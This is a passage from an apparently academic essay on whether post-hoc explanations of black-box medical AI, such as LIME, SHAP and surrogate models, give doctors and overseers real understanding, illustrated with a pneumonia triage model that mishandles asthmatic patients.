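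Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose "Justifiable AI", a hypothetical system that would generate such arguments. The doctor would check them against the medical facts, and the patient would check them against her values. They model it partly on a program that explains why a photograph shows a western grebe by pointing to features of the species, whether or not the image classifier used them. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws lessons from Singapore, likewise suggests that if a tool is not explainable, regulators could judge it by its justifiability.

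This is persuasive about Hal's own decision, provided that his doctor can confirm the side effects and the likely gain in time without the algorithm. But an overseer deciding whether the hospital should keep using the algorithm needs to know about the badminton, because chemotherapy may be right for the next badminton player. Good arguments from another source would make the fault harder to find. For example, when the triage software keeps a severe asthmatic at home, a system of this kind could truthfully mention the risk of catching an infection in hospital, and the doctor might never learn that the software made its decision because of the asthma.

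### The defence, step by step

Hatherley and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Critics infer that post-hoc explanations do not benefit users from the fact that they do not replicate the model's reasoning.
2. Explanations can bring benefits without replicating that reasoning. They can help users predict the model's outputs, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.
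3. Human experts' explanations are also inexact, and often biased, but medicine relies on them.
4. Developers can reduce the risks, such as overconfidence and misleading explanations.
5. Post-hoc explanations are therefore worth having, together with other measures, although they do not solve the black-box problem.

The defenders' reply to the critics' inference is sound, since something can be useful without being an exact copy. Páez, whom the defenders quote in support, agrees on this point but does not accept that functional understanding is enough when the stakes are high. The defenders cite experiments for the first two benefits, including one in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps than with the model's output alone.

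They also argue that the black-box problem is more than one problem. They take three ethical worries from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. Doctors who cannot follow a model's reasoning may not be justified in accepting its outputs, may miss its biases, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Suppose a doctor wants to admit a patient with severe asthma and the triage software advises against it. An explanation that identifies asthma as the reason exposes the bias and helps to settle the disagreement, because the doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule "refer if severe" does neither, and it wrongly implies that the software would have referred this patient. Both explanations are approximate, but only the first correctly describes the part of the model's behaviour that matters here.

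The proposals for reducing risk mostly address the doctor's habits. Software could make her wait thirty seconds, or record her own judgment, before it shows its advice. This may stop her from accepting an explanation too quickly, but she still won't know whether it is correct. Another proposal is to combine several explanations, which helps when they err in different ways. But ten surrogates fitted to patients without asthma would all produce the rule "refer if severe", and their agreement would make the doctor more confident without showing that the rule is correct.

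### Can a match by chance give understanding?

When they present the critics' case, Hatherley and colleagues write that any correspondence between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning process is "merely a matter of chance". They never dispute this, and reply only that explanations are useful anyway. But they also claim that explanations can give a doctor some causal understanding.

The two statements are consistent only if "reasoning process" means the model's internal computation. LIME fits its coefficients to what the model does with altered inputs, so it is not luck when the resulting formula correctly shows that asthma lowers the chance of referral, though any resemblance to the model's own formula may be. If both were luck, a doctor's correct predictions would be lucky guesses, which are not understanding. Defenders therefore have to reject the remark about chance as it applies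 to how outputs depend on inputs, and they need evidence of how often a given method gets that dependence right.

Correct predictions about ordinary patients would not be enough to show that a surrogate relies on the same information as the triage software. Suppose that every asthmatic patient's record, and no other record, also lists an inhaler. A surrogate fitted to these records could use the inhaler in place of asthma and still predict every output. A doctor who believed the surrogate would wrongly expect the software to refer a severe asthmatic if the inhaler were deleted from the record. Only an intervention, such as deleting the inhaler and leaving the asthma, can show whether the software uses the inhaler or the asthma.

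### Reasons that would not change the decision

In a note, Hatherley and colleagues concede a difficulty for the claim about justification, which is that insincere justifications "cannot be reliably action guiding". They imagine a manager who rejects an improvement to an organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money. The money really is lacking, so the justification is good, but the manager's actual motive is worry about how the change would affect their own role. The manager would still refuse if the money became available.

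Approximate explanations can mislead in the same way without anyone being insincere. A doctor who relied on the linear fit might tell a mild asthmatic that the software recommended against hospital partly because of the asthma. But the recommendation would have been the same without it. If the patient later turned out not to have asthma, the doctor might run the software again, expecting a different answer.

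It matters here whether the doctor is justifying her own decision or the software's. She may examine the patient, find the signs mild and decide against admission for that reason. If she would have decided otherwise had the signs been severe, her justification is sincere whatever the software computed, and the explanation only prompted her to look. But if she relies only on the software's advice, the reasons she passes on will guide action only if they affect the software's output. An explanation can supply such reasons without replicating the model's computation, but it must correctly identify which changes in the patient would alter the output.

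### The comparison with human experts

The claim that medicine already relies on inexact human explanations has a longer history. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. They want explanations of algorithmic decisions to resemble the ones people give for their own actions, which refer to beliefs, desires and reasons, rather than describe a system's "architectural innards".

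People can be wrong about their own reasons. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and explained a choice they had never made. But when the researchers later asked people tricked in this way to choose again, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for.

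Giving a reason can therefore change what a person does next, and it also commits them to that reason. If a doctor says that severe signs call for admission and then sends a severe patient home, her colleagues can ask her to explain why. A surrogate's explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. If the explanation is wrong, the model will keep behaving in the way the explanation left out.

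Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attacks a different part of the comparison between AI and people. The double-standard argument has two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, nobody should complain that it is not transparent enough. Hill denies the second premise without disputing the first. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and much the same in everyone, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and may lead to decisions that no person would make. Hill's examples extend to an AI that destroys humanity, but the chest X-ray networks are enough to illustrate the point. A hospital has some idea of the mistakes that radiologists make, and would not expect one to diagnose an infection from the label that marks left and right.

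Hill's contrast is weaker for a single model that its developers no longer change. Testers can run such a model on thousands of altered patient records, which they cannot do with a doctor. The model's mistakes may be less familiar than a person's, but they are much easier to look for. That is a good reason to expect more evidence for an explanation of a model than for a doctor's account of her own judgment.

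The double-standard argument does not remove the need for such evidence. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, holds that explanations resembling human reasons will often be enough for assessing whether an automated decision is justified, but requires that they be able to track the system's behaviour. The explanation "refer if severe" fails this fidelity requirement for severe asthmatics, even though it sounds like something a doctor would say.

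### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium long before anyone could explain how they worked. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine should treat AI the same way, because knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy and plausible theories have often been worse guides than careful testing. Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity* that, on this view, hospitals should judge a model by the standards they apply to other interventions, preferably with randomised controlled trials that measure patient outcomes. If the model does well, its opacity is acceptable. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) compares the model to a hammer, which people judge by the job done with it, without asking how it works.

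Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, consider the process that justifies trusting a system, not only its outcomes. They list four sources of justification: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a record of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Grote finds the list promising but too vague, since it does not specify how accurate or robust a medical model would have to be.

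Durán and Jongsma also object that explaining one opaque algorithm with another only moves the question of opacity to the second algorithm. This objection is fair when an explanation comes without evidence. But someone can compare a readable surrogate, such as a short decision tree, with its model by running both on the same patients, without understanding how the algorithm built the tree.

Holm distinguishes two views about when a doctor is justified in using a black-box model's output. On the Explanation View, the doctor must have access to an explanation of why the model produced it. On the Validation View, the model only needs to have passed the tests used for drugs and medical devices. Hatherley and colleagues are committed to neither view. They claim that explanations help, but many things can help with a treatment without being required for its use.

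Holm favours the Explanation View wherever doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can report that the model is accurate and describe the side effects, but cannot tell her why it ranks this treatment above less drastic ones. Muralidharan and colleagues would reply that the patient needs medical reasons for the operation, which an account of the model might not contain. They seem right about what she needs in order to choose. But the doctor also has to judge whether the ranking reflects what is unusual about this patient, and that requires knowing what the ranking depends on.

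Trials also have limits. Grote points out that a model's overall performance may not establish that it is reliable for a particular patient. Suppose doctors working alone judge 950 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients correctly, with their mistakes spread over all kinds of patients. The triage software judges 970 correctly, so a trial would favour it, even though it is wrong about every severe asthmatic. Separate results for severe asthmatics would reveal the fault, but somebody would first have to think of checking them, and an explanation that mentioned asthma would give them a reason to do so.

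A good result may also fail to carry over to another hospital. Grote contrasts models with drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug's effects will hold outside a trial if the participants were varied enough. A system for detecting a diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, answer that being open about how a model was developed deals with this problem better than explaining its outputs. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for recorded differences, such as age or ethnicity. But saliency maps revealed that the chest X-ray networks relied on laterality markers,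 which a table of patients' ages would not have shown. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly concedes that explanations are valuable for predicting the conditions under which a thing will work.

In some decisions, people are owed more than a good result. *"Just" Accuracy?* replies to London that allocating medical resources fairly requires explainability. Babic and colleagues agree that allocating scarce dialysis machines raises questions of fairness, but conclude that hospitals should in that case use a model that people can read, even if it is somewhat less accurate. They think accuracy matters more than understanding for a network that detects irregular heartbeats.

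Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They also criticize many arguments for explainability for assuming that the AI decides alone, when in practice a doctor would weigh its output with other evidence.

### What the institution has to explain

Theunissen and Browning think that accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations both depend on trust in the people behind a system. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A consent form reassures a patient before surgery only because she already trusts the institution of medicine, with its long training, certificates and peer oversight. In the same way, a heat map will reassure a doctor only if she has grounds to trust those who designed and deployed the model. An institutional explanation is meant to supply these grounds by describing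 how the designers worked with doctors, tested the system on site, and will keep it reliable.

The last part matters because conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible at the time, when doctors had little else to go on, but no longer defensible eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed. They therefore want institutions to state when they will audit a system and what remains uncertain about it.

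Theunissen and Browning also apply the idea to the pneumonia project. London had defended the asthma prediction as actuarially correct, given the treatment asthmatics received. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post-hoc explanation would not have stopped doctors from misreading the prediction, because it would have included asthma but not the treatment, which consisted of many small measures. Only people who knew how the hospital cared for asthmatics could supply that information.

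They are right that an explanation of a model does not explain the world. But they go too far when they add that an interpretable system would probably have helped the doctors no more than an accuracy report. A readable rule first alerted the original team to asthma, which an accuracy report would not have revealed. The doctors' knowledge of intensive care became useful once they had the rule to apply it to.

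Hatherley and colleagues present institutional explanations as an addition that makes post-hoc explanations more meaningful. Theunissen and Browning say doctors find post-hoc explanations useful because they already regard the system as institutionally reliable, "not vice-versa". On either view, an institution can only vouch for what it has examined. The triage software's makers could truthfully report that they had consulted doctors, collected varied data and planned yearly audits, and still know nothing about the severe asthmatics. The report would be more useful if the makers also covered the explanations and named the kinds of patients on whom they had checked them.

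## Can an explanation that is partly false still give understanding?

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation is either wrong somewhere or makes the model it explains unnecessary. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer form of this dilemma, in which a surrogate is either unfaithful to its model or of unknown faithfulness. If people knew that the surrogate was completely faithful, the original model would no longer be a black box under the paper's definitions.

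They also argue that surrogates lead to a regress. Suppose M₂ is a surrogate for the black-box model M₁. If M₂ represents M₁ faithfully and in enough detail, M₁ is interpretable and M₂ is unnecessary. If it does not, they say, the relation between the two is opaque, and someone must build M₃ to explain it. Either M₃ is complete, which again makes the surrogates unnecessary, or it needs an M₄, and so on without end.

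But running a surrogate and its target on the same inputs shows how their outputs differ, so no third model is needed. The same reply applies to Durán and Jongsma's similar objection. If there are more than a handful of possible inputs, the comparison would cover only a sample and its result would be uncertain, but further testing reduces that uncertainty without adding another layer of explanation.

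The other half of the dilemma holds for explanations that give an output for every input. The linear fit, with its cut-off, makes the same decisions as the triage software, so a hospital that wanted those decisions could use the fit instead. Where no simple model performs as well as the black box, a simple surrogate that covers every patient must sometimes disagree with it.

### True statements that could not replace the model

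Many explanations do not cover every patient. A statement can be true of a model without exception and still be useless as a substitute for it, and one branch of research sets out to produce such statements. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules* is one example; *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the model's output. For a model h, an input x and a set of features H, this means that

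h(x′) = h(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on all the features in H,

and that the guarantee fails if anyone removes a feature from H. The triage model is small enough to list them all:

| Patient | Decision | Facts that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, asthma | Do not refer | Asthma |
| Severe, no asthma | Refer | Severe signs and no asthma, together |
| Mild, no asthma | Do not refer | Mild signs |
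| Mild, asthma | Do not refer | Mild signs; or, separately, asthma |

Afroogh and colleagues claim that explanations of complex models cannot be both faithful and easy to follow. The top row is a counterexample, at least for this small model. "Asthma guarantees that the software will not refer" is short and has no exceptions, yet it could not replace the software, because it gives no decision for anyone without asthma.

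Such guarantees are harder to obtain for real models. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how researchers compute them for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, by translating the whole model into logical formulas. This requires access to the model's internals, and the guarantee covers only the predicted class, not the model's confidence. According to *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), there is always an explanation that guarantees the output if all inputs have the same size, but in other settings its existence depends on the model and on which parts of an input the explanation may use. Even when one exists, it may be too long to read, since in the worst case it lists the entire input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports proofs that finding explanations both readable and faithful is computationally intractable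 for most non-trivial models.

A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a doctor learns only that asthma guarantees the decision about a patient with mild signs. She may wrongly infer that the software would have referred this patient if the patient did not have asthma, when in fact the mild signs guarantee the same decision. Truth is therefore not enough for functional understanding, and the dispute about partly false explanations has to be about which falsehoods do damage.

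One of Rudin's two relevant arguments is that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This is persuasive when nobody knows which tenth is wrong, but a doctor who knows that "refer if severe" fails only for severe asthmatics can rely on it for everyone else. The conclusion that people can't trust the black box also needs more support, since a model can be right about patients even when the explanation of it is bad.

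Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features from the model. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. For instance, if the effect of age follows a curve, a linear model will miss part of it and may use race to make up the difference, even if COMPAS does not use race.

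Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and accepts that they can be useful. A trend helps overseers predict the model's outputs for people like those in the data. Functional understanding also requires predicting how an output would change if one fact in somebody's record were different, and a trend may be no help at all with that.

### The argument from idealised models in science

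The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to the critics in 2022. Their complaint, which he calls the rationalisation objection, is that a post-hoc explanation merely rationalises an output and so produces "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. Post-hoc explanations consist of models that do not compute the same function as the black-box model.
2. These models represent the black-box model imperfectly, and sometimes give different outputs.
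3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that post-hoc explanations do not provide significant understanding. This conclusion is milder than the critics' claim because it allows that the explanations provide a little understanding, though too little for the purposes people want them for. Fleisher thinks the milder conclusion is easier to defend.

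He grants the first two premises and denies the third. He holds that people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone alters another, and it may have exceptions and hold only in some circumstances. This is close to functional understanding, except that he does not require people to know the range. He argues that scientists gain this kind of understanding from models that work quite differently from the things they represent and make imperfect predictions about them.

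His main example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n, with R as a constant. The law belongs to a model in which molecules take up no appreciable space and do not attract each other. Real molecules do both. The van der Waals equation corrects for this with two constants, a for the attraction and b for the space:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

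For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure close to 1 bar and differ by about 0.4%. If the same gas is compressed to half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. The ideal gas law is therefore very accurate for thin, warm gases but poor for dense or cold ones. A student who learns it still understands something about why a sealed container may burst in a fire.

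Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this sort an idealisation. Fleisher names three benefits of idealisations, which he also treats as signs that a falsehood is more than a mistake. He finds all three in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input.

Simplifying a model makes it easy enough for people to follow. A linear equation with a few features, for example, is easier to follow than a neural network.

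Flagging means giving a factor an obviously false value to show that it makes no difference. For example, the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which physicists take as a sign that they can ignore that attraction. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a photograph that had no important influence on the model's label.

The last sign is a focus on one causal pattern among many. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, and biologists have explained how this could evolve with a model in which bats that share receive more food in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Sex and chance affect real bats, but the model leaves them out because including them would hide the effect of sharing. LIME similarly leaves out the effects of large changes to an input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can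 more easily achieve a small rise in income than a complete change of circumstances.

However, flagging and focusing are hard to combine in a single explanation. In flagging, the modeller leaves something out because it makes no difference, whereas in focusing the modeller leaves it out even though it does. Biologists who use the bat model know that sex and chance make a difference even though the model omits them. Someone looking at a LIME explanation with ten features cannot tell whether the eleventh is missing because the model hardly uses it, because it matters only when it changes a lot, or because the list was limited to ten.

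Fleisher notes that anyone can make up a simple false model, and he counts the three signs as evidence only when a model also predicts well. His argument shows that being partly false does not rule out understanding, but it does not show how often LIME's falsehoods resemble those of the gas law.

### Which distortions are harmless?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with an idealisation that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The limit later had to be dropped because it blamed farms disproportionately.

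Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot explain what was wrong with the Dutch one. Sullivan borrows a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account of "minimalist" idealisation allows a modeller to distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. The Dutch model's limit on how far road nitrogen travels fails this test, because that distance makes a large difference to how much of the pollution comes from roads. The limit would have been harmless if the question had been only how far nitrogen from farms spreads.

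Sullivan also requires a justified practice, meaning that modellers need good reasons to think that a distortion is harmless. Physicists have such reasons for the gas law. They can derive a more exact equation from the theory of molecules and extend it with as many corrections as they like:

PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. As the gas gets thinner, n/V shrinks, each correction tends towards zero, and the ideal gas law remains. Physicists therefore know why they can ignore the interactions between molecules in a thin gas.

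To apply the test to explanations of AI models, Sullivan suggests three possible rules. With h for the black-box model and g for the explanation, they are:

- **Map:** g(x) = h(x) for every input x, so that the two always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black-box model's output unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

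Map does not test which features the explanation picks out, so a surrogate could pass it by matching the outputs using the wrong features, as Rudin fears. Elimination addresses this problem directly and can be tested on one decision at a time. Prob is less strict. Sullivan thinks it may suit a developer looking for bugs, whereas a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

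Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fail. In one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the black-box model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Map is a harsh standard for LIME, because LIME fits each surrogate to a single neighbourhood. The evidence on elimination is more troubling, though indirect. She knew of no experiment that tested it, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature did not show up in LIME or SHAP explanations, which means the explanations distorted something that makes a difference.

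Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations can mislead even though each one is a true statement about the model, because someone has to choose which of many counterfactuals to show and may leave out what mattered most. Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan largely because of her sex, but would have approved it if she had less debt. A counterfactual meant to help her get a loan will mention the debt, because she can change that. This would be reasonable advice, but it would explain the refusal very poorly because it omits her sex.

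Advice also has to be right about the world. If the applicant changes jobs to raise her income, she will have spent less time with her current employer, which may make the model more likely to reject her. An explanation of the model can ignore such links between features if the model does, but advice has to account for them. Sullivan cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues, which found that most work on such advice does not try to represent these links. She concludes that a counterfactual can be a legitimate idealisation for one purpose and a deceptive one for another, and that people need to know which purpose it serves.

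As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. Each explanation would then need to capture only part of the model's behaviour. But people using this approach would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations. Sullivan expects it to suit engineers auditing a model better than users, because several explanations may confuse users.

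### The test applied to the triage model

The rule "refer if severe" leaves out asthma. It fails map because it mispredicts the software's decision for the 30 severe asthmatics. It matches the software on 97% of patients, so it would pass prob if the threshold were 95%. A lenient threshold would therefore let through the one explanation that omits the software's only fault.

Whether the rule passes elimination depends on what "removing" a feature means. If it means deleting asthma from the record, the decision changes only for the 30 severe asthmatics. If it means letting asthma take either value, the decision also changes for the 170 severe patients without asthma, because the software would stop referring them if they had it. The rule then passes only for the 800 patients with mild signs. The second reading is better for a doctor who wants to know what the decision depends on, because it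 partly depends on asthma for all 200 severe patients, including the 170 for whom the rule gives the right answer.

The linear fit, g = 0.25 + 0.5S − 0.5A with a cut-off of 0.5, passes the map rule because it gives the right decision for all four kinds of patient. It trivially passes the elimination rule because it treats neither feature as irrelevant. But its asthma coefficient is −0.5 for every patient, although asthma makes no difference when the signs are mild. Sullivan's rules do not detect this distortion because none of them involves comparing the size of an effect in the explanation with its size in the model.

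Her broader test does detect it once someone specifies the question. For example, a doctor might want to know whether the software would refer a mild asthmatic if he did not have asthma. If she works out both scores from the surrogate, she gets −0.25 with asthma and 0.25 without. Both are below the cut-off, so she correctly concludes that the decision would be the same. If she sees only a bar chart in which asthma counts as heavily as severity, she will probably conclude that the decision would change. The surrogate is identical in both cases, but replacing the software's multiplication with addition is harmful only in the second.

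For this reason, the final step in Sullivan's framework is to test what users take from an explanation. She points out that the gas law succeeds partly because its users know enough physics to recognise the idealisation. Most people who see an explanation of an AI model have no comparable training.

### Truth within stated limits

Oh defends post-hoc explanations with "bounded factivity", which requires an explanation to be true only within explicitly acknowledged limits. On this view, an approximate explanation can keep its value if its users know where and how it departs from the model, it makes testable predictions, and the conditions under which it applies are clear.

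For example, the severity rule, "the software refers severe patients", is false, but it becomes true when limited to patients without asthma, and it is still just as easy to understand. The only hard part is finding that limit, which nobody could have done by studying the rule.

Oh also argues, in reply to Rudin, that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect match to the world should be willing to accept an explanation's imperfect match to a model. This analogy overlooks a difference that matters to an overseer. When a hospital uses a readable model, doctors read the rules that determine the decision, however badly those rules fit the world. When it uses a black-box model with a surrogate, doctors read the surrogate's rules, but the black-box model determines the decision.

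Oh's case study comes from research on type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied more on nerve structures and two less-studied kinds of hormone-producing cell than on the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also suggested that clusters of these hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the association statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass.

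This is a good example of how an approximate explanation can help science, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations described the models correctly. The researchers confirmed the finding by measuring tissue, and the measurements would have come out the same even if the models had not used the distance to fat cells. A wrong explanation can still help a scientist if it leads to a right hypothesis, but an overseer who wants to know what a model depends on needs an explanation that describes the model correctly.

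Oh has since narrowed the claim. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show how the world works, because a model can predict every outcome by a process unlike the one in nature. Explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must support with other evidence. This argument does not undermine functional understanding of a model, and Oh and Jin say that methods that look only at inputs and outputs are best suited to providing it.

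Bounded factivity also lacks measurable criteria. Oh concedes that the 2024 paper does not provide them or settle what limits would be sufficient. Without such criteria, a developer could add "this explanation is approximate" to every screen and claim to have acknowledged the limits, even though a doctor would learn nothing about her patient from the warning.

### Where an explanation stops working

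The comparison with the gas law is weakest when it comes to knowing the approximation's limits. Physicists know that the law fails for dense and cold gases, roughly how large the error will be, and which equation to use instead. Users of a local surrogate usually know only that it applies "near" the input. LIME weights its artificial variants by closeness to the input, but the width of the neighbourhood is a chosen setting and does not show how far from the input the surrogate still matches the model.

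A linear explanation can stop being accurate a very small distance from the input it explains. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which inputs that meant the same thing to a person received vastly different linear explanations. The paper also points out that SHAP chooses its weights to reproduce the Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the features, rather than to make the linear model accurate near the input. SHAP values were therefore not designed to predict the effect of a small change.

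*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method that searches for the missing range. It looks for an interval for each feature such that the local surrogate is guaranteed to match the model as long as every feature stays within its interval. For "refer if severe", the result would be "any severity, no asthma", which is the limit a doctor needs. The paper also reports that misleading explanations had much poorer regions, so a small region is a warning that the explanation may mislead.

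*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) addresses the harder case in which a tester can only run the model and see its outputs. The tester looks for a region around the input where the explanation's quality, such as its fidelity, stays above a chosen level. A region of continuous values contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of runs can certify it completely. The method therefore aims to be right with high probability, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

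People who cannot run the model are much worse off. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers a group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. To check one person's explanation, they need other people who fall within the region where it is supposed to hold, and the smaller the region, the more data they need. Regions shrink quickly as features are added. A region that spans half the range of each feature contains half of all possible inputs if there is one feature, but only about one in a million if there are 20. Real patients cluster together, so a region may contain a larger share of them, but the paper finds that typical local explanations apply only to extremely small regions when there are many features. It concludes that this kind of audit is impossible in many cases.

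### What would count as a good record?

Fleisher addresses the related doubt that, if nobody understands a black-box model, nobody can be sure that an explanation of it is more than a plausible story. He answers that scientists are in roughly the same position. They can understand the climate or the evolution of bats only through models, and they trust those models because of their empirical record and their power to predict and explain. He thinks explanations of AI models should meet the same standards. He admits that many do not meet them yet, partly because different methods often disagree about the same output, but he sees no reason in principle why they could not.

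This is a fair reply to the charge that approximate explanations are inherently worthless, but it makes their value depend entirely on their track record, and local explanations have much less of one than scientific laws do. Scientists have tested the gas law for well over a century, on many gases, and every test bears on the same equation. LIME produces a new equation for each patient. When a doctor first sees that equation, its only record is its fit to the artificial variants LIME used to produce it.

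An explanation method can have a track record. Suppose that testers check LIME's explanations for 1,000 patients and find that 950 correctly predict how the model responds to small changes in its input. A doctor then has some reason to trust the next explanation if her patient resembles those 1,000. But if most of the 50 failures involved patients with severe asthma, she has little reason to trust an explanation for such a patient. To justify her trust, a fidelity check must either test the individual explanation on new inputs close to her patient's or report how well the method does for patients of that kind.

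*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) develops the scientific standard further by applying the ideas of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen held that a good theory must be empirically adequate but need not be literally true. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything people could observe, including things nobody has observed yet. For a black-box model, the observable facts are its outputs on every input someone could give it, so an explanation's agreement with past outputs is only part of the evidence that it is empirically adequate.

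The missing part may be the decisive one. Oh and Jin describe a similar problem with models that detect disease. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones on the X-ray table, ordinary testing will never show whether a network detects the disease or the position, however many images the testers collect. They need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which they have to find or create. Testing an explanation is easier, because testers can usually edit a patient's record and run the model again. A hospital with no severe asthmatics could have exposed the fault in "refer if severe" by adding asthma to one severe patient's record.

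The choice of test cases also affects how good a record looks. Afroogh and colleagues observe that explanation models tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the patient would reverse the decision. The gas law is similarly less accurate near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and engineers know not to use it there. Doctors cannot avoid borderline patients, and these are the patients whose results they are most likely to want explained. A fidelity score averaged over all patients, most of whom are easy cases, could therefore be high even if the explanations were wrong for most of the borderline ones.

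## Do people shown explanations predict the model or decide better?

Experiments on people shown explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they feel they understand it.

Of these three outcomes, only prediction is direct evidence of functional understanding. A person can do well on one outcome and badly on another. A doctor who can predict the triage software perfectly may still accept its bad advice when she is in a hurry, and a doctor who examines every patient herself may decide correctly without learning anything about the software.

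### Predicting the model

Defenders cite the experiment in Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) as evidence of functional understanding. In one task, 782 people judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one.

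A control group saw no explanations. Four other groups each saw a different kind: the importance of each feature to the model in general, the contribution of each feature to the prediction at hand, the most similar known cases, or a counterfactual. At the end, all participants answered right-or-wrong questions about the model and rated how well they understood it.

The benefit depended on the explanation and the task. Wang and Yin chose two tasks that differ in how much people know about them. In a pilot study, 83% said they had more prior knowledge of reoffending than of the forest task. They judged explanations by whether they improved understanding of the model, helped people notice when it was uncertain, and led people to trust it to the right degree. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations did none of these things on the forest task. On the reoffending task,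 showing each feature's contribution achieved more of them than the other kinds of explanation did. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), a follow-up with a third experiment and a more complex model, came to the same conclusions.

The experiment therefore supports only the claim that some explanations help people predict some models, mainly on subjects they already know about. Hatherley and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from it. The result is encouraging for doctors, who know a great deal about medicine, but their knowledge may help less when a model contradicts it, as the triage software does with asthma.

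In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new or altered inputs. They thought earlier tests had been too easy because some explanations reveal the output. A LIME explanation, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. They therefore asked people only about inputs that had not been explained, and compared people's scores on the same questions before and after they saw explanations. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that someone who just gave the true answer would score only 50%.

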